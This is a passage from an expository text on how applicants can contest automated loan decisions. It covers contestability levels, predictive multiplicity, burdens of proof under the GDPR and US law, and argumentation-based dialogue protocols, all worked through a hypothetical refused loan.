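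The analyst can hold the lender to the reasons it recorded when it made the decision, so that it cannot search for better ones later. But the lender could have recorded a convenient reason from the start. Comparing justifications across cases does not fully solve this problem. Zhou and Joachims found frequent contradictions, but honest justifications also sometimes contradict a model because they simplify it, and no obvious cut-off separated honest justifications from dishonest ones. They recommend that auditors examine the system's decisions as a whole. An auditor could check whether the lender also refuses men who have small debts and seven-month gaps, or enforces N2 mainly against women.

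## Deciding which evidence is enough to overturn a decision

The applicant can prove that she repaid €4,000 and took parental leave, and her what-if queries show that both facts affect the estimate. The analyst must still decide whether this is enough to reverse the refusal. Freiesleben and colleagues give the most precise account of when evidence is enough, ranking it by what it establishes, from an error somewhere in the model to a wrong decision about this applicant.

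### What makes a decision wrong

A lender wants to know whether an applicant will repay, which nobody can observe in advance. Let y be 1 if she would repay and 0 if she would not, and let a decision be 1 for approval and 0 for refusal. Freiesleben and colleagues distinguish two kinds of correct decision from the one the lender actually makes:

| Decision | Definition | In the loan case |
|---|---|---|
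| Normatively correct | d* = y | Approve if she would in fact repay |
| Epistemically correct | d(x) = 1 if p(x) > τ, otherwise 0 | Approve if more than 65% of people with her true details repay |
| Actual | d̂(x̃) = 1 if p̂(x̃) > τ, otherwise 0 | Refuse, because 0.58 is below 0.65 |

"Normatively" refers here to the lender's own aim of lending to people who will repay, not to whether that aim is good or to written norms such as the debt limit. A decision can be correct in one sense but not the other. If everything known about an applicant counts against her, refusing her is epistemically correct, but it is normatively incorrect if she would later have won the lottery and repaid.

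They then define four levels of contestability, with the strongest ground for reversal at the top:

| Level | What is wrong |
|---|---|
| Normative contestability | The decision about her differs from d* |
| Epistemic contestability | The decision about her differs from d(x) |
| Somewhere contestability | The model decides wrongly for some set of details close to hers |
| Somewhere inaccuracy | The model's estimate is wrong for some set of details close to hers |

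If the lender has recorded an applicant's details correctly, an epistemically wrong decision about her is also a wrong decision in her neighbourhood, and a wrong decision requires a wrong estimate. The reverse does not hold. Most models are inaccurate somewhere, so an inaccuracy near the applicant gives the analyst little reason to change the decision about her.

### Why common explanations show only a nearby error

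Freiesleben and colleagues trained a decision tree on German data about 1,000 borrowers. It refused an applicant who had asked for a loan of 1,344 but would have approved a request for 1,382. Asking for more money should not help, so something is wrong with the model. But the refusal may have been right and the approval at 1,382 the mistake. (They let this tree overfit its training data. It classified 68% of test cases correctly, slightly worse than approving everyone, since 70% of the borrowers were good risks.)

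They prove the point with an artificial example in which the true probabilities are known. Each applicant has a single detail, x, between 0 and 1. The true probability of repayment is p(x) = x and the threshold is 0.5. The model's estimate rises and then wrongly falls:

p̂(x) = 2x if x < 0.5, and 2 − 2x otherwise

The model estimates 0.4 for an applicant at x = 0.2 and refuses her, which is correct because the true probability is 0.2. She could learn from a counterfactual explanation that the model would have approved her at x = 0.26, where it estimates 0.52. If she believes that such similar people should get the same decision, she can correctly infer that the model is wrong about one of them, but it is wrong about the person at 0.26, who should also have been refused.

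LIME (Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations) fits a straight line to the model's estimates around one person. At x = 0.6 that line slopes downwards, although a higher x should help the applicant. The estimate there is wrong, at 0.8 instead of 0.6, but the model still correctly approves this applicant and decides correctly for everyone with x between 0.5 and 0.7. The conflict therefore reveals an inaccurate estimate but no wrong decision.

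The argument is weaker for Anchors, a method that finds conditions under which the model almost always gives the same decision. In the example, the model approves everyone between about 0.25 and 0.75, while a sensible person might hold that any x below 0.5 is sufficient reason to refuse. This conflict reveals wrong approvals below 0.5, but Freiesleben and colleagues place their applicant at 0.55, where approval is right and the person's rule does not apply. If a correct rule did cover the applicant and the model contradicted it, the rule alone would show that her decision was wrong. Such rules are hard to find in practice. For example, large debts can outweigh even a very high salary, which many people would say is enough for a loan.

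There is also an exception for reasons that the law forbids, such as race. As Huang and Grote argue, a counterfactual that exposes such a reason can be enough for a challenge, whether or not the model predicted well. But the counterfactual often needs supporting evidence. For example, Kyle Behm, an American with bipolar disorder, was rejected for low-skilled service jobs after scoring badly on personality tests. A counterfactual about the test score would have helped him only with evidence that his illness had lowered the score and did not affect his work. Freiesleben and colleagues do not address discrimination, so their result concerns only whether a prediction was right.

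### Disagreement among equally good models

Some choices in training a model are arbitrary, such as the random seed that starts the process. Different choices can produce models that perform equally well overall but disagree about particular people, which researchers call predictive multiplicity. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that a lender with no good reason to prefer its own model has no better reason to believe that model's prediction than the other models' predictions.

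Suppose the lender corrects the applicant's debt and runs her file through 40 equally good models, and 14 approve her. Theorem 4 of their paper gives a lower bound on the probability that a model drawn from this process decides her case wrongly:

P(d̂ ≠ d) ≥ min{P(d̂ = 1), P(d̂ = 0)}

The estimate of this bound is min(14/40, 26/40) = 0.35. If the epistemically correct decision is approval, the 26 models that refuse are wrong, and if it is refusal, the 14 that approve are wrong. Either way, at least 35% of the models are wrong about her.

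The 0.35 probability is an average over the models the lender might have trained. It is not the chance that this refusal was wrong, because the refusal came from the particular model the lender did train. If refusal is the correct decision, that model was right and the 14 that approved her were wrong. The formula also doesn't depend on which way the majority went. It would still give 0.35 if 26 models had approved her, although her case would then look much better.

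The bound also cannot exceed 0.5, because the smaller of two shares is at most half, so it cannot by itself show that a decision is more likely wrong than right. Freiesleben and colleagues list multiplicity among the kinds of evidence that can warrant reversal, but their theorem supports only the weaker conclusion that the lender should not rely on the model alone for this applicant. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), a study of college admissions, similarly describes decisions as hard to justify when they depend on which of several equally defensible models an organisation happened to deploy.

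*Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues, 2026) calls the same minimum the "conflict ratio" and tests how to measure it. In artificial data where half the cases had random outcomes, 10,000 models trained on one fixed dataset missed much of the conflict because they all behaved alike. Using 200 models, each trained on a different random resample of the data, came close to the true ratios. In data on criminal defendants, at least some of 500 models disagreed about 48% of people, compared with 52% for a complete set of more than two million small decision trees.

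A lender could therefore make its decisions look secure by varying only the random seed. Even without such manipulation, a ratio of zero is weak evidence that a decision is right. In this case, all 40 models would lack a field for parental leave. But the lender could also object to a generous definition of "equally good". Frohnapfel and colleagues, in experiments on artificial data and on employment, included models up to ten percentage points less accurate than the best one, which was right about 78% of the time.

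They recommend that lenders bring in a human when the ratio is high. They consider this good practice beyond what the AI Act requires, but they read the Act's documentation rules, which mention accuracy "for specific persons", as a reason for suppliers to provide the tool. Bringing in a human is a sensible use of the 14 approvals for an applicant at 0.63, just below the threshold.

### Wrong inputs

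Under Theorem 5, the original decision was epistemically wrong if the lender's model is epistemically correct, the applicant can prove her true details, and the model reaches a different decision with those details. A lender that denied the first condition, which looks demanding, would be questioning the model it relies on.

The applicant's bank statement proves repayment, which meets the second condition, but she fails the third because her corrected estimate is only 0.63. The same bank statement would be enough for someone whose corrected estimate was 0.66.

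The theorem on wrong inputs assumes that the model is right and the file is wrong, while the theorem on multiplicity assumes that the file is right and the model may be wrong. An applicant can still use both in turn, as lawyers do when they plead in the alternative. She should correct the file first, because if it wrongly lists €9,000 of debt, a disagreement among 40 models using that figure is not evidence about her.

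### Evidence the model never saw

Parental leave is what Freiesleben and colleagues call overruling evidence, meaning information outside the model's inputs that would change the epistemically correct decision. If X stands for the model's inputs and E for the additional evidence, then E overrules when

d_X(x) ≠ d_X,E(x, e)

In their example, a professor accuses a student of cheating, and the student produces drafts, handwritten notes and the document's version history. The accusation may have been reasonable given only the submitted text, but the additional evidence makes it unreasonable. They base this on the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's 1947 principle of total evidence, under which people should form their beliefs using all the evidence they have.

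They support it with Theorem 6. It compares two lenders that know the true probabilities, one using only X and the other using X and E. According to the theorem, the better-informed lender makes no more normatively incorrect decisions on average:

P(d_X,E ≠ d*) ≤ P(d_X ≠ d*)

This is true in general only if the threshold is 0.5. The first step of the proof assumes that approving everyone whose probability of repaying exceeds τ produces the fewest errors. But a lender makes the fewest errors by approving everyone who is more likely than not to repay, which means a threshold of 0.5. A lender with a threshold of 0.65 refuses people with probabilities between 0.5 and 0.65, most of whom would repay.

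Suppose that 70% of a group of applicants would repay and the lender cannot tell them apart. It approves them all, and 30% of its decisions are errors. New evidence then splits the group into halves with repayment probabilities of 60% and 80%. The lender now refuses the first half, of whom 60% would have repaid, and approves the second half, of whom 20% default. Its error rate rises to 40%.

The lender is still better off, because its threshold implies that a bad loan costs more than a lost good customer. At exactly 0.65 it is indifferent between approving and refusing, which makes the two costs stand in the ratio 0.65 to 0.35. Weighting the errors accordingly gives:

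| Applicants | Decision | Error rate | Weighted cost per applicant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole group at 0.7 | Approve | 0.30 | 0.30 × 0.65 = 0.195 |
| Half at 0.6 | Refuse | 0.60 | 0.60 × 0.35 = 0.210 |
| Half at 0.8 | Approve | 0.20 | 0.20 × 0.65 = 0.130 |
| Average after the split | | 0.40 | 0.170 |

The theorem holds for any threshold if we measure weighted costs instead of counting errors. An applicant can still use the corrected version to argue that a lender acts against its own interests when it ignores relevant evidence. But it guarantees less for applicants as a group. In this example, the lender saves money by refusing people it used to approve, most of whom would have repaid.

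The law also limits the principle of total evidence. The credit directive bars lenders from using health data in the assessment, however well the data might predict repayment. Evidence about parental leave raises a similar problem. If people returning from leave had repaid less often in the past, perhaps because employers had paid them less, a perfectly informed lender might lower its estimate of an applicant's chance of repaying after learning that she had taken leave. Whether the lender may do so is a question about discrimination, which a theorem about errors can't answer.

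Nobody can calculate d_X,E for this applicant, because the lender has no repayment records that distinguish parental leave from unemployment. Freiesleben and colleagues accept that the roles are then reversed and the applicant has to explain why her evidence should change the estimate. The 0.69 from her query, which assumes she worked throughout, is a fair substitute only if leave from a secure job predicts repayment about as well as work does. The analyst should also ask questions whose answers could hurt her case, such as whether she returned to the same job, because she will naturally send only evidence that helps it.

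### What the GDPR may already provide

According to Freiesleben and colleagues, people in the EU arguably have rights to all three kinds of evidence. They read the right to express a point of view, in Article 22 of the GDPR, as covering additional evidence such as the employer's letter. They think the right to an explanation may include what-if access and information about how much equally good models disagree. They rely mainly on Recital 71, which calls for appropriate statistical procedures and for measures to correct inaccurate data and reduce the risk of errors. They doubt that a lender should automate the decision at all if it cannot provide such evidence.

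This reading of the GDPR is strongest for incorrect data, because the regulation expressly lets people see and correct their data. It is also plausible for additional evidence, although a right to submit a letter does not oblige anyone to change the estimate. It is hardest to support for model disagreement. Recitals guide interpretation but do not create duties by themselves. In Dun & Bradstreet, the CJEU required an explanation of the procedure actually applied to the customer's data, and a lender could reply that it never applied the other 39 models.

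Freiesleben and colleagues also deliberately hold lenders to their own values. The applicant could use the framework to argue that she clears the threshold of 0.65, but not that the threshold is too strict or that the data reflect past discrimination. This helps in practice because most disputes never reach a court, and a lender finds it awkward to reject its own principles. But the approach assumes that the lender wants to find its mistakes. Freiesleben and colleagues leave open who should provide the evidence, and who should mediate, when the lender would rather not find them.

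### Who has to prove what

Sometimes the analyst is still unsure after considering all the evidence. Courts deal with this through the burden of proof, which determines who loses if a fact remains unproven. Usually each party must prove its own claims, but *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (2025) notes exceptions for weaker parties such as consumers. It also warns that an AI system must recognise when a fact is unproven and apply these rules instead of guessing.

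*Burden of Persuasion in Argumentation* (Calegari and Sartor, 2020) distinguishes the burden of production, which requires a party to put forward some evidence, from the burden of persuasion, which requires a party to convince the decision maker to the required standard. The two burdens can fall on different parties. In a murder trial, the defendant may have to produce evidence of self-defence, after which the prosecution must persuade the court that it was not self-defence.

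The formal model first labels each argument accepted, rejected or undecided. One argument attacks another by giving a reason to reject it. An argument is accepted if every argument that attacks it is rejected, rejected if an accepted argument attacks it, and undecided otherwise. Suppose the employer's letter and an older payroll record give different dates, so the analyst cannot tell whether leave explains the gap. The arguments for and against this explanation attack each other with equal strength, so both remain undecided. The refusal depends on them, so it remains undecided too.

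A second stage uses the burden of persuasion to settle what is undecided:

| Who must persuade | Argument that fails | Result under the gap limit |
|---|---|---|
| The applicant, that leave accounts for the gap | Hers | The exception does not apply, and the refusal stands |
| The lender, that it does not | The lender's | The exception applies, and the refusal falls |

The evidence is identical in both rows, so a lender that doesn't state who carries the burden leaves part of the outcome to the analyst. The model also covers the steps within an argument. If the applicant carries the burden and doubt remains about whether the letter is genuine, she loses even if nobody disputes what it says.

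Under Article 16 of the GDPR, the person who wants a correction must prove that the new data are accurate. Häuselmann and Custers (2024), in *The Right to Rectification and Inferred Personal Data*, find that people can easily meet this requirement for facts but not for predictions, which concern events that have not happened. The applicant can prove that she owes €5,000 but not that 0.58 was the wrong probability. The lender must be able to show that it complied with its general duty to keep data accurate.

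The CJEU has limited how much proof an organisation may demand. Its press release *Right to erasure (‘right to be forgotten’)* (2022) reports that people who want Google to remove a search result must prove that the information is manifestly inaccurate, but do not need a court judgment against the website. In *Case C-247/23, Deldits* (2025), about gender data in a Hungarian register, the court allowed authorities to require relevant and sufficient evidence that they could reasonably ask of the person, but not proof of surgery. By analogy, the lender may ask for a bank statement or a letter from the creditor, but should not insist on a particular document that the applicant cannot get.

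Under American law, a credit reporting agency must remove or change a disputed entry that it cannot verify, so the agency bears the risk of missing evidence. If neither side had documents about the €4,000, the applicant would probably lose under Article 16 and win in the United States. The American rule may let some people get true debts removed from their files, but errors are common enough to make it attractive. *The law requires companies to delete disputed unverified information from consumer reports*, by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, cites an estimate that one in five Americans has an error on at least one credit report.

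### Evidence that only the lender holds

A burden of proof is unfair if the other party controls the evidence. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (Cen, Ismael and Zheng, 2026) describes a "Catch-22" in American lawsuits. A claimant cannot justify a request for access to a system without evidence of a fault, and cannot get that evidence without access.

Defendants sought the source code of TrueAllele, a program that analyses DNA evidence, in 24 reviewed proceedings, and courts refused to order its disclosure in 21 of them. In one refusal, a Californian court relied on published descriptions of the method and on validation studies, much of which came from the program's developer. A New Jersey court later ordered disclosure, noting that the developer had written six of the seven studies it considered. The defence in that case could point to a similar program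 whose code contained a design choice that overstated the likelihood of guilt. The defence knew about that choice only because another court had ordered disclosure of that program's code.

Cen and colleagues propose that courts test whether access is relevant and proportionate and whether a reasonable alternative exists. One kind of access can often replace another. The loan applicant only needs to know how many of the 40 models approved her corrected file, and the lender can tell the analyst that without revealing any of them. Since only the lender can train the models, it should have to produce this count. If it refuses, the analyst should not treat the missing evidence as a weakness in the applicant's case.

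### How strong the proof must be

The standard for starting a review, which Huang and Grote call the "triggering" standard, should be low, because an applicant wrongly refused a review may lose a loan, while a mistaken review takes some of the lender's staff time. A conflict ratio of 0.35, or a counterfactual that contradicts common sense, could reasonably meet this standard. Before reversing a decision on disputed facts, a lender could require proof that a fact is more likely true than not, which is the usual civil standard in common-law countries.

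This standard is different from the lending threshold. The analyst can be 95% sure that the applicant took parental leave and still think she has only a 63% chance of repaying. The applicant should not have to prove that she will repay, because no borrower could prove that to a high standard.

For the hypothetical lender, a workable allocation would be:

| Issue | What the applicant must produce | What the lender must then show | If doubt remains |
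|---|---|---|---|
| Debt | A document showing the repayment | That €9,000 is still correct | Use €5,000 and run the model again |
| Model disagreement | Nothing | How many equally good models approve her | Have the analyst assess the case without relying on the estimate alone |
| Parental leave | A letter from her employer | That leave does not account for the gap | Apply the exception and do not enter the leave as a gap |

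The lender could object that this makes it lend to people who may default. The last row needs the most care, because the credit directive allows a loan only if the assessment indicates that the applicant is likely to repay. The lender's burden should therefore cover only the reason for the gap, not her overall creditworthiness. If she had taken leave but the estimate without the gap were 0.50, the analyst should uphold the refusal. Here the estimate without the gap is 0.69, so the lender would need another reason to refuse her.

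## Specifying the permitted dialogue

The applicant now knows what she has to prove, but the lender could still make this hard by giving a new reason for the refusal each time she answers an old one, or by ignoring any document that its complaint form has no box for. A protocol limits this by setting rules for what each party may put forward, when, and what ends the exchange. Explanations alone do not allow such an exchange. Leofante and colleagues criticise common explanation methods for giving no opportunity for follow-up questions.

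Most designs for such protocols come from formal argumentation, a field of logic and computer science that studies how to draw conclusions from conflicting reasons.

### Arguments and attacks

The computer scientist Phan Minh Dung published the field's basic theory in 1995. Xydis, Castagna and colleagues, in *Applications of Argumentation-based dialogues*, consider it probably the best known and most used formalism in computational argumentation. Dung's theory ignores what arguments contain and records only which ones attack which. A framework is a pair

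AF = (Args, Att)

where Args is a set of arguments and Att is the list of attacks between them. The loan case has four main arguments:

- Debt limit: refuse, because her debts exceed €7,000.
- Repayment: her debts are only €5,000, as her proof of repayment shows.
- Gap limit: refuse, because her employment gap exceeds six months.
- Leave: parental leave accounts for the gap, so the gap limit does not apply.

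Repayment attacks Debt limit, and Leave attacks Gap limit.

A set of arguments is conflict-free if none of its members attacks itself or another member. A conflict-free set is admissible if it also attacks every argument that attacks one of its members. The set {Debt limit, Gap limit} is conflict-free because the lender's two reasons are compatible, but it is not admissible because it does not attack the applicant's arguments against it. The set {Repayment, Leave} is admissible because no argument attacks either of its members.

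The choice of test matters when two arguments attack each other. Suppose again that the employer's letter and a payroll record give different dates for the leave. Each document defends itself by attacking the other, so {letter} and {payroll record} are both admissible. A stricter test accepts only the arguments in the grounded set, which is built by starting with the arguments that nothing attacks, adding those that they defend, and continuing until there is nothing left to add. Here the grounded set is empty, so neither document is acceptable. *A General Framework for Sound Assumption-based Argumentation Dialogues* (Fan and Toni, 2014) calls the first kind of reasoning credulous and the second sceptical.

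The payroll record is enough for the lender to win if it only has to show that "she was not on leave" is admissible, but not if it has to show that the claim is grounded. Likewise, if the applicant has to establish that she was on leave, she wins under the first test and loses under the second. A protocol should therefore name both the test and the claim it applies to, because together they determine who loses a tie, much as a burden of persuasion does.

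Dung's theory cannot represent which part of an argument is attacked. Later theories give arguments an internal structure, and Xydis and colleagues describe three kinds of attack on it. The applicant undermines the lender's argument when she uses proof of repayment to attack its premise that she owes more than €7,000. She undercuts it when she invokes the parental-leave exception, accepting that the gap lasted seven months but denying that the rule applies. She rebuts it when she attacks the conclusion directly, for instance by arguing that she deserves the loan as a reliable customer.

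### Kinds of dialogue

Also in 1995, Douglas Walton and Erik Krabbe classified dialogues by how they start, what each participant wants and what the dialogue is meant to achieve. A challenge can involve several of their types:

| Type | Starting point | Purpose | In the loan case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information-seeking | Someone needs information | Exchange it | She asks what debts the file records |
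| Inquiry | Something needs proof | Prove or disprove it | Both sides compare documents to establish what she owed |
| Persuasion | Opinions conflict | Resolve or clarify the issue | She argues against the refusal, and the lender defends it |

Aler Tubella and colleagues' procedure for questioning an opaque model is an information-seeking dialogue. Walton and Krabbe's list of dialogue types also includes deliberation about what to do and negotiation between parties with conflicting interests. A challenge turns into a negotiation if the lender offers the applicant €10,000 to drop her complaint. She might welcome the offer, but it would leave the wrong debt in her file, so the lender should correct the file whether or not she accepts.

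Inquiry and persuasion differ in how much the result depends on what the parties choose to say. *An Inquiry Dialogue System*, by Black and Hunter, was motivated by medicine, where people with different knowledge need to cooperate. Its agents jointly build arguments that neither could build alone. In the loan case, the applicant knows that she took parental leave, and the lender's staff know that the policy has an exception for it. The argument that would help her needs both facts.

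Black and Hunter provide a protocol that states the legal moves and a strategy that selects exactly one of them. They prove that a dialogue that follows both reaches the same outcome as a single agent who held both parties' beliefs. Pooling the beliefs would also produce this outcome, but it could breach privacy or require too much communication. In the dialogue, the parties share only what may be relevant.

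This guarantee is attractive for the applicant because neither side can win by being cleverer. But it holds only if both sides follow the strategy, and a lender that wants to keep its refusal has a motive not to mention the exception. The lender should therefore run the factual part of a challenge as an inquiry, with a duty to disclose any record or rule that might help the applicant. It can keep persuasion for real disagreements, such as whether a gap of this kind helps predict repayment. Black and Hunter point out that one dialogue can contain another, so a single procedure can include both.

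### What a protocol must fix

Xydis and colleagues describe the usual components of a dialogue system. A move has a sender, a type (such as assert, question, challenge or retract) and a content. The system keeps a history of the moves, and the protocol determines which ones are legal next. Many systems also record commitments, so that a party who has asserted something cannot assert the opposite without first retracting it. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026) adds rules on relevance and on when a dialogue ends. For the invented lender, a protocol could look like this:

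| What to fix | Possible rule |
|---|---|
| Language | Ordinary prose, which the reviewer matches to the lender's norms and records, including facts for which the model has no field |
| Legal moves | Ask for a reason, deny a premise, submit a document, cite a norm, dispute a ranking, withdraw a statement |
| Turns | The parties alternate, with any number of arguments in one turn |
| Time limits | Two weeks for the lender, a month and a reminder for the applicant |
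| Relative strengths | A published ranking, for example a recent bank statement above an older file entry |
| Termination | The dialogue ends when the party whose turn it is can offer nothing that would change the result |

Small differences in such rules can decide a case. One of Walton and Krabbe's systems, the "permissive persuasion dialogue", requires each party to reply to everything the other said in the last turn, apart from concessions and retractions. This would help the applicant, because the lender would have to respond to her proof of repayment. It also bars counterarguments, which would hurt her, and ends the dialogue after a fixed number of turns, which would benefit a lender that saves its best point for last.

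The formal models discussed here count turns and set no deadlines in days, so the lender has to add deadlines and decide what happens when a party misses one. If the lender misses its deadline, the reviewer should treat the applicant's argument as unanswered and move on. The same rule would be harsher on the applicant, who may be ill, afraid or waiting for a creditor to send her a document, so the table gives her more time and a reminder.

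### The dialogue model of Dignum and colleagues

Argumentation researchers had studied many kinds of dialogue, but Dignum and colleagues found none that covered the process of contesting a decision. Their own proposal is in effect a persuasion dialogue between the decision subject and a representative of the decision maker. Each argument is a pair consisting of a premise and a conclusion, in a language on which the two have agreed. There are three types:

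- A supposition argument states a conclusion without evidence, such as "this loan should be refused".
- An association argument ties a conclusion to its premises, such as "refuse, because her debts exceed €7,000".
- A perception argument rests on a perceived fact, such as "the file records debts of €9,000".

Supposition arguments let the parties put forward points without justifying them until someone questions them. The other party can easily dispute such an argument by supposing the opposite, which amounts to asking "why?". The first party must then find a better argument for the same conclusion.

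A party can dispute an association argument either by presenting a stronger argument for a conflicting conclusion or by disputing a premise. When a party puts forward an association argument, suppositions support its premises, so the opponent can question any of them in the same way as an opening claim. Perception arguments are harder to dispute, but a party can do so by showing that the system's input was wrong or that the system misread it.

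Suppositions are generally the weakest type and perceptions the strongest. The other rankings depend on the context of the case.

The representative speaks first, in support of the decision, and the parties then take turns. The arguments given so far must entail the decision after each of the representative's turns and no longer entail it after each of the decision subject's. The appeal succeeds if the representative cannot make such an argument, and fails if the decision subject cannot.

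The possible dialogues about a contested decision form a tree with the decision at its root. Each branch is one dialogue, and its end can be labelled with the obligations that follow from the dialogue's result.

Dignum and colleagues leave the technical details to *Explanatory Compliance*, a 2024 workshop paper by Loizos Michael. That paper is probably brief, because the call for papers in XLoKR's *The Fifth Workshop on Explainable Logic-Based Knowledge Representation* (2024) asked for extended abstracts of two to five pages. A lender building the system would have to settle many details itself.

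### Seven kinds of objection

Dignum and colleagues give seven examples of objections that a decision subject might raise. They intend the list as an illustration, since the permitted types depend on the decision and on the law and policy that govern the institution. The loan applicant could use all seven:

| Objection based on | What it claims | In the loan case |
|---|---|---|
| Values | The decision is unfair | It is unfair to penalise parents for taking leave |
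| Norms | The decision departs from a norm | The law requires the lender to use accurate information |
| Factual error | The record is wrong | She owes €5,000, not €9,000 |
| Instantiation error | The institution chose the wrong norm or applied the right one incorrectly | The lender applied a limit meant for unsecured loans to a secured one |
| Misplaced "counts-as" | The institution put a fact in the wrong category | The lender counted parental leave as unemployment |
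| Similarity | The institution treated someone alike differently | The lender approved a man with the same income, debts and gap |
| Counterexample | Something the institution called the only way is not the only way | The lender accepts only unbroken employment as proof of stable income, but a permanent contract proves it too |

The categories overlap, so the lender should not dismiss a good objection just because the applicant filed it under the wrong heading. Parental leave appears in the table under both values and "counts-as", and the applicant could also present it as an instantiation error. Dignum and colleagues' example for norms, that the bank recently approved other people in the same income bracket, looks just as much like an objection based on similarity.

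### The loan case, move by move

The parental-leave exception needs a small adjustment before it fits this model. It undercuts the gap limit, but the model allows a party only to defend a conflicting conclusion or to dispute a premise. Rewriting the exception as "do not refuse" would bring back the conflict with the debt limit, so a better solution is to give the gap limit an explicit second premise:

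gap(a) > 6 and limit_applies(a) ⇒ refuse(a)

The lender can suppose that the limit applies, and the exception gives the applicant a way to dispute that premise. The dialogue then runs as follows:

| Move | Party | Argument | Does the refusal follow? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lender | Supposes that the loan should be refused | Yes |
| 2 | Applicant | Supposes that it should not, which asks for a reason | No |
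| 3 | Lender | Cites the debt limit, supposing that she owes more than €7,000 | Yes |
| 4 | Applicant | Proves the repayment, which leaves debts of €5,000 | No |
| 5 | Lender | Cites the gap limit, supposing that it applies to her | Yes |
| 6 | Applicant | Cites the parental-leave exception, with her employer's letter | No |

At move 5 the lender might prefer to defend the debt limit by citing the €9,000 in its file. If the ranking places a recent proof of repayment above an older file entry, that argument would not restore the refusal, so the lender would need another one.

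If the lender has only these two limits, move 6 ends the dialogue and the appeal succeeds, because the lender must support the refusal and has run out of reasons. The applicant has still not proved that she should get the loan. Her supposition in move 2 and the lender's in move 1 continue to cancel each other out.

If the lender's policy also includes the threshold, it could cite the 0.58 as a seventh move. In the eighth move, the applicant would ask the lender to rerun the model with the correct debt and without entering her leave as a gap. The result is 0.69, so the dialogue ends with that move.

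Suppose the lender had cited the threshold first and the protocol allowed one piece of evidence per turn. The applicant submits her proof of repayment, and the corrected estimate is 0.63. This still leads to a refusal, so she loses because she has not reversed the result, even though she has the employer's letter ready. Submitting the letter first would not help, since the estimate would be 0.64. The lender must therefore allow several arguments in one turn. The model permits this because a point in the tree can hold a set of arguments.

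The lender should also have to give all its reasons at once. In the six-move version, it mentions the gap only after losing the argument about the debt. If each party took two weeks per turn, the lender would concede ten weeks after her denial in move 2. If the lender gave every reason in the letter of refusal, she could answer them all in her first reply, and the lender could concede two weeks later, well within the month that the GDPR allows.

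The tree of possible dialogues would also be smaller. A lender that may give five reasons one at a time can give them in 120 different orders. The applicant's case involves only two limits and two documents, so her position is easy to read from the tree. She wins if she has both documents, whichever limit the lender cites first, but if she has only one, she loses as soon as the lender cites the limit it doesn't answer. A reviewer could use the tree at the start to tell her which documents she needs.

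### A prototype arbitrator

Programs can already work out the result of such a dialogue. One prototype is *An Automated Arbitrator for Contesting Dialogues* by Christodoulos Ioannou and Loizos Michael, listed in the programme of AICOM's 2024 workshop track *AI Compliance Mechanisms for Legal/Ethical Norms*. It adds each new argument to those already made and determines whether the bank's refusal follows from them. If neither the refusal nor its opposite follows, the bank must provide another argument or lose.

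The example is also a refused loan, which the bank justifies by the applicant's low credit score and high caregiving obligations. She replies that she has been a good customer for a long time, and the bank answers that her balance has been low for more than a year. She then points out that her score is 590, not 582 as recorded. This briefly removes the bank's evidence, but the bank replies that any score below 600 is low. Her correction is right but, like the corrected estimate of 0.63, does not change the result.

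The bank next explains that her caregiving obligations are high because she is a woman with two children. She objects that gender should not determine this, which leaves the bank without sufficient support for its refusal.

She wins this last exchange because Ioannou and Michael classified her objection as a perception argument, the type their program reserves for facts, so it outranks the bank's association between gender and caregiving. But her objection is a claim about what the bank ought to do. If they had entered it as a supposition, the bank's association would have defeated it and the refusal would have stood. Discrimination law supports the result they chose, but the program did not derive it from the law.

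The prototype shows that a computer can keep track of the dialogue, but not yet that it can handle a dispute nobody prepared for, because its designers wrote all the arguments and rankings in advance for one scripted dialogue. They used ChatGPT to match differently worded statements to the prepared arguments and found the matches highly consistent. They suggest supporting freely chosen arguments as a next step.

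### Dialogues built on assumptions

The dialogues of Fan and Toni use assumption-based argumentation, in which an argument derives a claim from assumptions by means of rules. Every assumption has at least one contrary, and one argument attacks another by deriving the contrary of an assumption on which it relies. This handles exceptions without the adjustment that the previous model needed. The dispute about the gap would consist of these elements, where ← means "if" and a rule with nothing after the arrow states a fact:

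| Element | Content | Who would supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | refuse ← long_gap, limit_applies | Lender |
| Rule | long_gap ← | Lender |
| Assumption | limit_applies | Lender |
| Contrary of limit_applies | limit_lifted | Either |
| Rule | limit_lifted ← parental_leave | Either |
| Rule | parental_leave ← | Applicant |

The parties build these arguments piece by piece. Each contribution has the form

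⟨sender, receiver, target, content, identifier⟩

Each contribution has a target, which is the earlier contribution it responds to, and a content, which is a claim, a rule, an assumption, a contrary or a "pass", meaning that the party adds nothing. One function determines whose turn it is, another determines which contributions are allowed, and a third determines whether the finished dialogue has the required properties. Neither party may repeat the same content in response to the same target, which prevents stalling by repetition. A contribution doesn't have to reverse the result on its own, which would help an applicant who submits her documents one at a time.

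Fan and Toni illustrate a dialogue with an example from the film *Twelve Angry Men*, in which two jurors discuss whether a boy is guilty of murder. One juror claims that the boy is innocent, on the assumption that nobody has proved him guilty. Two witnesses speak against that assumption, but the second contradicts the first and has poor eyesight. Both jurors supply points for and against the claim, and the dialogue ends when both pass.

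Everything the parties disclose in a dialogue δ forms a joint framework, F_δ. Fan and Toni's soundness result concerns the claim χ with which the dialogue began. If the dialogue follows the appropriate rules and passes the final test, then

χ is acceptable in F_δ

where "acceptable" can mean admissible, grounded or ideal, depending on the rules used. (A claim is ideal if it rests on an admissible set that belongs to every largest possible admissible set.) A lender with software of this kind could be sure that the program had not announced a winner whom the disclosed arguments failed to support.

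The guarantee covers only what the parties said. If the applicant never mentions her parental leave, nothing attacks the assumption that the limit applies, and the refusal is acceptable in all three senses. The theorem would also hold if the lender had invented the gap, since Fan and Toni explicitly allow agents to put forward made-up rules. Soundness holds in only one direction, so a failed dialogue does not by itself prove the claim unacceptable. Black and Hunter's guarantee is stronger because it covers everything the parties believe, but it requires them to cooperate. Fan and Toni's assumptions are more realistic for a lender and an applicant in dispute, so the protocol has to secure honesty in other ways, such as requiring documents and penalising a lender that conceals them.

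### Who ranks the arguments

In every model that relies on relative strength, someone must decide which arguments are stronger. The prototype assumes that there is a correct ranking, which the arbitrator knows but the parties may not. An applicant could therefore spend weeks obtaining a letter without knowing that the lender's records outrank it.

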